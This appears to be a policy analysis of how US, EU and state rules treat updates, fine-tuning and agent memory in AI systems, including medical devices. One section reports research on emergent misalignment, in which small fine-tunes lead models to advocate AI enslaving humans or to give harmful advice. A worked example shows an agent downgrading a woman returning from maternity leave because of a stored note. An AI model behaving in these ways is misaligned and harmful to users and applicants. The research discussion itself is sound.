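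FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) defines AI with the same "human-defined objectives" wording as title 15 of the U.S. Code. That definition leaves out learning, but it only determines which guidance a manufacturer should read. Even if software that reads X-rays didn't count as AI, its maker would still need FDA's permission for a significant change. FDA has also drafted guidance on change plans for devices in general.

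### Locked and adaptive algorithms

FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The AI devices FDA had authorised by then typically had locked algorithms, and the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for adaptive ones.

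FDA divided adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. In one of its hypothetical examples, a phone app describes skin lesions to dermatologists. A copy of the model learns from real-world images, and the manufacturer tests that copy before distributing it. A model can therefore learn every day while the device that doctors use changes only twice a year. The distinction is useful to regulators because patients are exposed only to the updates.

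The definition of "locked" suits image classifiers better than it suits language models. A chatbot with frozen weights doesn't change with use, but its answers to the same input can vary, as Usama and Qadir found. It is therefore neither locked nor adaptive under the 2019 definitions. The 2024 guidance avoids this problem by focusing on how and how often the manufacturer plans to change the device. Under that guidance, a device updated once a year or less is "primarily 'locked'".

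### The 2022 statute

FDA warned in 2019 that it might need more statutory authority to carry out its proposal in full. Congress provided that authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new application or clearance for a change consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA has accepted. The section does not mention AI, software or learning.

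The device has to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak model authorised by promising that it will improve with use. A device that went through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

Under Section 515C, competitors that use the device as a predicate must compare their products with the version FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version changed under the plan. Suppose FDA clears a device that finds 92% of tumours, and its plan permits an update that finds 90% but gives fewer false alarms. A competitor whose device finds 88% must compare it with the original 92%, not the updated 90%. This helps prevent performance from slowly declining through a chain of products that each seem close enough to the last. According to FDA, the updated version can serve as a predicate once it has later been cleared itself.

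### What a plan contains

Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory expert, reports in *Small Change* that FDA's final guidance differed little from its 2023 draft, except that it expanded the scope from machine learning to AI. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts of a plan. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way.

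| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for software that reads X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance expected afterwards | Retrain every three months on new scans to find more collapsed lungs |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with criteria that each update must meet | Test each version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data |
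| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | More alerts could distract radiologists, so the protocol also limits false alarms |

The 2024 text describes three types of change that may be suitable. A manufacturer can improve performance by retraining the model on the same kind of input from the same population. It can add inputs, such as the patient's age or images from another company's scanner. It can also make some changes to how people use the device, for example by validating it for a subgroup of the patients FDA already authorised it for. Each change must be specific enough to test, and FDA recommends including only a limited number.

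A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. FDA also generally expects the "indications for use", meaning the condition and patients the device is for, to stay the same, because it finds most changes to them hard to assess in advance. The 2019 paper was more permissive and suggested that a plan might let software progress from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definitive diagnosis, or be used for a new group of patients.

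If a manufacturer doesn't fix the faults FDA finds in its plan, FDA can still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Changing an accepted plan generally requires a new submission. Departing from an accepted plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA could seize it or seek a court injunction.

### Automatic updates and local versions

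The FDA's guidance covers models that engineers update by hand and models that software updates automatically, and it calls the automatic updates "continuous learning". The manufacturer has to state which method it will use for each change, how often updates will happen, and whether every copy of the device will receive the same one. If copies will differ, perhaps because each adjusts to its own hospital, the manufacturer's plan should explain which local conditions justify the differences.

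The FDA guidance clearly covers both a model that updates itself overnight and one that engineers retrain monthly, although the second is an awkward case for the general definitions of AI.

FDA is more cautious about models that update themselves. It says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic changes, and notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the changes can go and recommends that they discuss such plans with the agency before applying. Most of the applications with plans that FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning, but the model in such a device can stay the same between releases. The guidance therefore shows that US law permits a device to learn continuously in use, but it doesn't show that any authorised device does so.

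### An X-ray reader with a minimum sensitivity

Suppose FDA authorises software that checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The plan allows retraining every three months, provided that the manufacturer can show a sensitivity of at least 90%, meaning that the software flags at least 90% of actual collapsed lungs. The plan also limits false alarms, because the software could otherwise reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every scan.

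A test on a sample of scans gives only an estimate of sensitivity. The protocol therefore requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to reach 90%. If s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of test scans that show a collapsed lung, the requirement is approximately

s − 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n) ≥ 0.90.

With 500 such scans, a version that finds 470 has a measured sensitivity of 94% and a lower limit of 91.9%, so it passes. A version that finds 460 has a measured sensitivity of 92% but a lower limit of 89.6%, so it fails. Finding 920 of 1,000 gives the same measured sensitivity of 92%, but the lower limit is 90.3%, so that version passes. A plan that sets a minimum sensitivity but not the size of the test therefore leaves the manufacturer considerable freedom.

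Assume that every version in the table below stays within the limit on false alarms.

| Proposed update | Can the manufacturer release it under the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on new scans of adults; finds 470 of 500 | Yes | It is a planned change and passes the test |
| Retrained in the same way; finds 460 of 500 | No | It fails the test, so the old version stays in use |
| Accepts images from a second company's scanner | Yes, if the plan includes this and the new images meet its criteria | The input is still a chest X-ray |
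| Reads children's X-rays | No | FDA authorised the device for adults |
| Also flags pneumonia | No | This is a new intended use |
| Retrains itself every night at each hospital | No | The plan describes quarterly retraining, not automatic local updates |

The pneumonia case comes from the 2019 paper. The original software checks the position of feeding tubes, and its manufacturer uses similar methods to train a model for pneumonia. FDA concludes that the new task may need a new submission.

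An improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another of FDA's examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to catch more cases. The new version catches no more cases, but it can detect the problem 15 minutes earlier. The manufacturer can't advertise the alarm as a prediction without further review, because the original tests did not cover predictions and doctors might respond differently to one. A rule that required review only when sensitivity fell would not have covered this change.

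### How the two EU rules fit together

In the EU, changes to an AI medical device can fall under two sets of rules. The Medical Devices Regulation and a companion regulation for laboratory tests require manufacturers to get approval for certain changes to a certified device. The AI Act adds a rule on substantial modification. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the EU's AI Board, both made up of representatives of the member states, endorsed joint guidance on how the two sets of rules apply together.

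MDCG treats "substantial modification" as an independent concept of the AI Act, so a change that matters under the AI Act may not matter under EU device law, or the reverse. The term "significant change" in device law adds to the confusion. It appears in separate guidance, MDCG (2020), which covers "legacy" devices with certificates under the older directives, but not how outside bodies assess changes to designs approved under the current rules.

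In the joint guidance, MDCG concludes that a pre-determined change covered by the AI Act's exemption isn't a change to the certified device under the Medical Devices Regulation either. One plan could therefore cover both laws, much as a US plan replaces a series of new submissions. Al-Faruque (2025) reported the new guidance on these changes in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*.

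This conclusion about device law has a weaker legal basis than its US equivalent. Congress wrote the US exemption into the device statute, whereas MDCG derives the EU exemption for devices from the AI Act's provisions on systems that continue to learn. MDCG's guidance isn't binding, and a court could decide that an exemption in the AI Act does not remove a duty in device law. A manufacturer whose engineers retrain its model every three months would also find it hard to show that the device "continues to learn".

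EU manufacturers also have less detailed guidance. According to MDCG, planned changes must be both "clearly specified" and "adaptable to the device's evolving nature", two requirements that are in tension. The technical documentation should describe the device's expected initial performance and how the manufacturer will validate later changes, and the clinical evaluation must account for those changes. An international forum of device regulators is preparing guidance on change control plans, and MDCG expects more detailed EU guidance will likely be based on it.

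Some learning devices in the EU get less outside scrutiny than the general rule suggests. Outside bodies assess the technical documentation of medium-risk devices by sampling, and MDCG confirms that this also applies to AI. An outside body could therefore certify a manufacturer without reading every product's change plan, and it is unclear whether the changes in the unread plans would count as "assessed". Hospitals that build AI devices for their own use don't need an outside body if they meet the conditions in the device regulations. MDCG concludes that these devices are not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's rule on substantial modification does not apply when a hospital retrains one.

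The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act made part of the MDCG guidance out of date. The guidance gives August 2027 as the start of the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices, but the amendments moved it to August 2028. The guidance also treats each unit of a device as separately placed on the market, so a copy sold after the start date would have to comply even if identical copies were already in use. The amendments instead extended the exemption for older systems to a whole "type and model".

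### Self-testing, limited disclosure and local drift

One objection to change plans is that manufacturers test their own updates and FDA does not review the results before each release. Under FDA's guidance, the manufacturer keeps the evidence it would otherwise have submitted in its own records. The reply is that FDA has already reviewed the tests and pass marks, and a manufacturer can't lower the pass marks after a disappointing result.

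That reply is fairly strong for a single update, but weaker for a long series. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the X-ray test by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If it uses the same scans every time, developers can also gradually fit the model to the test. The 2019 paper suggested measures to limit what developers learn from repeated use of test data. A good plan would also limit the number of attempts, or require a stricter result after each failure.

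The public sees less of these plans than FDA does, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summaries. FDA recommends that the summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that updates must achieve. The labelling should tell users that the device has a plan and, where appropriate, describe the updates and current performance. That would help a radiologist who wants to know what changed last month more than it would help an outside researcher. The researcher can learn from the summaries that a plan exists but may not be able to tell how often the manufacturer has used it, since updates under a plan require no new submission.

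Local drift is the hardest problem for a device that adapts to each hospital. Testing every local version on the same central set of scans would show whether it still works in general, but not whether it works for the patients it has adapted to. Testing on local patients would show that, but small hospitals have too few of them. If a hospital has 40 scans that show a collapsed lung and its version finds 38, the measured sensitivity is 95%, but the lower limit from the same formula is only 88%, so the version would fail a 90% requirement.

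FDA can require a manufacturer to justify local changes, limit them and give notice if the device doesn't work as intended. These powers make local learning easier to control, but they don't give a small hospital enough patients to test the changes. The manufacturer could combine results from similar hospitals or wait for more cases, though the model may have changed again by then. For a small hospital, the safer choice is probably a model that learns centrally and changes only when the manufacturer releases a tested version to everyone.

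## Who is responsible when a third party fine-tunes a model?

A third party that fine-tunes a model can become responsible for the result under two parts of the EU AI Act. If the model is part of a high-risk AI system, the third party becomes the system's new provider when it substantially modifies or repurposes the system. If the model is a general-purpose AI model, the third party becomes the model's provider when the change is significant. The European Commission normally expects a change to be significant only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used in the original training, and almost no fine-tuning comes close to that amount.

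Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an openly available language model on 20,000 old job applications and sells the result as a recruitment tool. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the whole tool meets the requirements. It is almost certainly not the provider of the model inside the tool, although the fine-tuning may have changed how the model rates every applicant.

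### Three ways to take over a high-risk system

Article 25, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in July 2026, describes three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else can become the provider of a high-risk system.

| What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | A staffing agency sells a vendor's CV-ranking tool as its own |
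| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A retailer retrains the tool on staff appraisals and uses it to decide promotions |
| Changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A company turns a general chatbot into a tool that shortlists applicants |

The second route, substantial modification, uses the Article 3(23) test, so a retailer that retrains the tool within limits its vendor has assessed remains a deployer. Article 25 mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently only for the first route, rebranding. A vendor and an agency can therefore agree that the vendor will keep the provider's duties when the agency rebrands the tool.

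A retailer that becomes a provider has to document and assess software that someone else built, so Article 25 requires the first provider to help. The European Union spelled out this duty in the July amendments. The first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The description of failure modes is especially useful after fine-tuning, because the new provider can check whether its training has made any of them worse.

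The first provider loses provider status only for "that specific AI system". If one of a vendor's 200 customers retrains its copy, the vendor remains responsible for the other 199 copies.

A first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This works for the maker of a general chatbot, but not for a vendor of recruitment software, whose system is already high-risk. However, the exception removes the whole paragraph containing the duty, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. On a literal reading, a chatbot maker that prohibits high-risk uses could therefore remain a provider alongside the customer that ignored the prohibition. The legislature probably meant to remove only the duty to cooperate, since that is the only consequence the exception mentions.

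Article 25(4) covers firms that supply a model or other component for someone else's high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a company that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download could sign an agreement with each firm that builds a recruitment tool on them.

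### A new purpose without any training

The third route is a change of purpose, which doesn't require a technical change. In one of CERRE's cases, a company licenses a chat system built on a large language model, writes a prompt template, and uses the system to filter job applicants by their CVs. This new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

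CERRE finds two variants harder. In the first, a company licenses the same chat system as an assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. In the second, university teachers use it to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers themselves. Nobody decided to turn the assistant into a recruitment or grading system, and no conformity assessment records an original purpose for it. A low threshold would make many ordinary employers and universities providers of high-risk systems, which CERRE thinks could conflict with the Act's risk-based approach.

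The comparison of candidates seems closer to the line than the summaries do. Someone who reads only the assistant's table of strengths and weaknesses has left much of the evaluation to the assistant, even if a person makes the final ranking.

The European Union postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules, so it will have no practical effect on recruitment tools until December 2027.

### The same model for as long as its provider develops it

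The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models ("models with systemic risk" in the Act) must also evaluate the models and protect them against attack, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

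The AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* explain when this happens. The Commission approved them in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November as C(2025) 7719. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

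Under paragraph 23, a model's life cycle starts with the large training run that builds its general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions, the final text makes clear that the compute threshold for a new model never applies to the original provider. A provider could use five times as much compute for later training as for the first run, and the result would legally be the same model.

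The provider's duties continue for as long as the model does, so this is less lenient than it sounds. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A company that trains its own model and releases a version every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would have one model with one set of documents to update.

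Later training by the provider can also create new duties. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), so providers must keep counting compute throughout the model's life cycle. If a provider trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, releases it, and then uses another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

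### One third of the original compute

For anyone else, the European Commission's basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. If a modifier trains the whole model on d further tokens, it crosses the threshold when

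6Nd > ⅓ × 6ND, or d > D/3.

The size of the model cancels out. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier crosses the threshold at about 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand novels, falls short by a factor of 50,000.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original training used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

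- a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for other general-purpose models

The table applies both thresholds to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took, the lower of the two fixed figures applies instead.

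| Further training | Compute in FLOP | Share of the original | Over a third of the original? | Over the fixed figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A modifier that can't estimate the original model's training compute reaches the fixed threshold at about 79 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the ordinary threshold. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the compute figure, but the original provider has little reason to disclose it.

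Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier that trains a model in several rounds has to add up the compute. Twelve monthly rounds of 500 billion tokens would each use about 3% of the original compute, but 40% together. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere. A running total doesn't help when different firms make the changes. If one firm adds 4 trillion tokens and passes the model to another that adds 4 trillion more, neither crosses the threshold, though together they have used more than half as much compute as the original training.

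It can also be unclear who the modifier is. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service but keep the weights on their own servers. The European Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the customer's fine-tuning is part of the original model's life cycle and cannot create a new model, however much compute it uses.

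### What a few thousand examples can do

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans or giving advice likely to harm the user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

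Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the deception in the original examples seems to matter.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on other harmful data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also found the effect after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed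 it.

All three teams knowingly used bad data, so the results don't show that an ordinary business's fine-tuning has this effect. But the effect required very little training. If each of the 6,000 code examples had 500 tokens, the set would total 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than a millionth of what the Commission's threshold requires.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. This too can take far less than a third of the compute used for the original training.

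### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. A threshold set relative to the original model's compute also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same text takes more compute.

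The Commission also reasons that a modification this large probably uses a lot of new data, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a data summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks the model's provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

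Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work on compliance in businesses that use AI, object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss changes that need little compute but substantially affect risk. They also expect modifiers to have trouble estimating compute without information from the original provider. The Commission can reply that the threshold is only indicative, so a smaller modification still counts if it causes a significant change.

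That reply is weaker for a model without systemic risk, because a modifier then becomes the provider only if the model's generality or capabilities change significantly. Emergent misalignment mainly changes what a model tends to do. A model that starts giving malicious advice may still be able to write the same essays and solve the same equations as before. The same is true of a model that stops refusing dangerous requests, although one could argue it has gained a capability in practice. For a model with systemic risk, the third part of the test could cover both cases.

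Endal and colleagues describe an alternative from Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who classify modifications by type and by their effect on risk. Hacker and Holweg count fine-tuning as a substantial modification, along with distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), altering parameters to remove safeguards, and changing the core architecture. They consider a change probably insubstantial if it leaves the model's risk profile, architecture, generality and purpose the same. Some people have also suggested extending the risk-based logic of Article 25 from systems to models, which Endal and colleagues consider an open question.

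Classifying changes by type is simple for modifiers to apply, but if every fine-tune counted, a firm would become a provider by teaching a model its house style. Testing the model's behaviour before and after the change would fit the evidence better, but it is hard to choose the questions. Betley and colleagues found a much lower rate of misaligned answers on a wider set of questions than on the eight they had selected, so a modifier that chose its own test could easily miss such answers.

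### The duties of a new provider

A third party that crosses the threshold takes on only part of the original provider's obligations. The European Commission limits the third party's technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary to the data it used. A firm that trains a model on another 6 trillion tokens has to describe those but not the original 15 trillion. A firm based outside the EU may also need to appoint a representative there.

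The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

This partly explains the high threshold. For most models, a lower threshold would mainly produce more documents about training data, without requiring anyone to test whether the fine-tuned model had become dangerous. For models with systemic risk, a lower threshold could require a ten-person company to do safety work designed for the largest AI developers, because it had fine-tuned a model to answer customers' emails.

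Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the Act requires of a firm that substantially modifies one of these models in the meantime. The firm might need information that the original provider does not yet have to produce.

### Who answers for a small change?

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for a third party's modification that falls below the threshold. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. Orrick mentions one exception, drawn from the Blue Guide, for a firm that releases the modified model under its own name or trademark.

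The Commission's reasoning gives this inference some support. If the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, that suggests it should foresee the effects of smaller ones when it assesses systemic risk. But paragraph 23 suggests the opposite, because it limits the model's life cycle to development by or for the provider and says that "different considerations apply" when somebody else modifies the model. On that reading, nobody would have to document a small fine-tune. Orrick warns that this could defeat the purpose of the transparency rules, since fine-tuning on new data can produce different biases and risks.

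Even if the original provider is responsible, the Act gives it no right to learn what modifiers have done. Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require reports of fine-tuning, allow audits, limit changes, and recover any fines that a modifier causes. These terms can work when a provider licenses its model to 50 known customers, but they work badly for open weights, which anybody can copy and alter without telling the provider.

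An open-source provider that sets strict licence terms can also lose its exemption from some of the documentation duties. To qualify, it must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. A requirement to report every fine-tune would be harder to justify on those grounds.

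Endal and colleagues offer modifiers two ways to deal with the uncertainty. A cautious firm can document every adaptation as if the provider's duties might apply. A more pragmatic firm can assume that those duties apply only if an adaptation crosses the compute threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risk. The second approach is cheaper, but the firm may need a stronger justification if an authority challenges it. Even the cautious approach only records what the firm did, and a firm could accurately describe 6,000 training examples without discovering how they changed the model.

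If the fine-tuned model goes into a high-risk system, part of the gap closes because the system's provider must meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The gap is widest for products outside the high-risk categories, such as a general companion app, where neither set of rules requires anyone to check what the fine-tuning changed.

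### California counts later training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law aims to prevent catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage.

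According to the statutory text on CounselStack, the count includes the original training run and any computing power the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" to an earlier model. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ after release, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

SB 53 also covers changes to models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, SB 53 therefore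 requires the original developer to publish a new report for some later versions of its model. But it doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers must decide which updates qualify.

*More on SB 53*, a blog post, criticises the wording for leaving unclear whether a modification by an unaffiliated third party counts. This matters because a frontier developer is defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases the weights, and an unrelated company then adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total is above 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much on its own, so on a natural reading neither is a frontier developer. Under the EU guidelines, the second company would become the model's provider, because it used compute equal to 37.5% of the original.

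California considered a broader approach in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a State Assembly analysis, the bill set a separate compute threshold for models created by fine-tuning. It also defined "post-training modification" broadly, to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards against misuse.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely adopts California's definitions, so the same uncertainty about third parties is likely to arise in New York.

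### Colorado's exemption for learning systems never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A business that made such a change counted as a developer, and a deployer had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days of the change. The amount of compute used made no difference, so the rule could have applied in full to a retailer that fine-tuned a recruitment tool on 2,000 biased hiring decisions.

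The Colorado text also had an exemption for systems that continue to learn, much like Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. A change from learning was not a substantial modification if the deployer (the organisation using the system) or its contractor had determined the change in advance in the deployer's initial impact assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The EU requires the provider to foresee the change, while Colorado gave that task to the deployer, which knows more about the people the system affects but usually much less about how the model learns.

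Colorado's 2024 Act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. The new law drops the category of high-risk AI systems and instead regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, with requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

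Because the new law's duties apply to decisions, a rejected applicant's rights should depend less on whether somebody recently fine-tuned the tool. But Morrison Foerster also reports that the legislature removed several of the 2024 Act's key requirements for developers and deployers. An applicant may be able to learn that an automated tool influenced the decision even if nobody checked how the latest fine-tuning changed the tool.

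## Do the rules cover memory, tools and agents built around an unchanged model?

The EU AI Act covers agents built around an unchanged model, and its rule on substantial modification can apply when only their memory, tools or instructions change. It is harder to tell when a substantial modification has happened, because an agent's behaviour can shift slightly with every task. Unless the provider keeps records of what the agent could draw on at each point, nobody can later work out what caused the shift.

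### How an agent changes while its model stays fixed

An agent is a model that software calls in a loop. At each step, the software gives the model a text containing instructions, a list of tools, relevant notes from memory and the results so far. The model replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search a database or send an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

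In symbols, the agent's action at step t is

a(t) = f(θ; I, T, M, h),

where θ stands for the weights, I for the instructions, T for the tools, M for the memory and h for the history of the current task. Training changes θ. In an agent, θ can stay the same for a year while everything after the semicolon changes.

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool rebuilds it as an agent. In March, a warehouse manager turns down three applicants with gaps in their employment, and the agent stores a note that this manager prefers unbroken work histories. In April, with the model's weights unchanged, the agent retrieves the note and ranks a woman returning from maternity leave 40th instead of 6th.

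Engineers call the instructions, tool logic and other software around the model the "harness". In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) argues that regulated lenders should let agents change only their harness, because a reviewer can compare two versions of an instruction line by line but can't break a change in weights into separate changes that can be named. But Akhtyamov accepts that a record of harness changes doesn't make an agent's behaviour reproducible. An agent with an identical harness can act differently if another company updates the underlying model or a tool returns different data.

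### Agents within the definitions

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider the omission deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They find that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). Its autonomy can range from asking permission for each action to completing a long task alone. It also influences its environment more directly than a chatbot, since it can issue refunds or change records.

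An agent also meets the general definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD, and probably the older wording in the U.S. Code, because it generates decisions for objectives that people have set.

The duties the Act places on an agent's provider depend on what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues examine nine kinds of agent, most with much the same architecture. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes code faces mainly transparency duties.

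Agents outside the high-risk categories therefore fall within the definition but face few requirements. Nannini and colleagues looked for requirements in other EU laws. The General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover standalone software. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it deals with security, and an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside it. They conclude that no EU law requires anyone to check before release that such an agent won't harm people in normal operation.

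### Is memory a form of self-learning?

The AI Act describes adaptiveness as "self-learning". The recruitment agent's note about the manager could meet that description, depending on whether the memory is part of the system or one of its inputs.

If the memory counts as an input, the agent has not learned anything, because its model maps texts to replies exactly as before. Any frozen model can give a new reply to a new text. This narrow reading matches both engineers' normal use of the word "learning" and ISO/IEC's definition of continuous learning.

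If the memory is part of the system, the system has changed, since it now gives the same input, the applicant's CV, a lower rank. Nannini and colleagues take this broader view of adaptiveness, and include accumulating memory, learning from examples within a conversation, and adjusting to feedback. The European Commission's emphasis on changes in behaviour also supports this view.

The broad reading is stronger for notes that the agent writes and retrieves by itself, because the provider designed that memory as a component. It is weaker for a document that a user uploads. It is also weaker if someone in HR types the note about the manager, since "self-learning" hardly describes a person changing a setting.

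The choice doesn't affect whether the Act applies, because a system doesn't have to be adaptive to be covered. It matters for two provisions on high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. One is the exemption in Article 43(4). A provider that planned for memory doesn't need this exemption, and neither does one that planned for monthly retraining.

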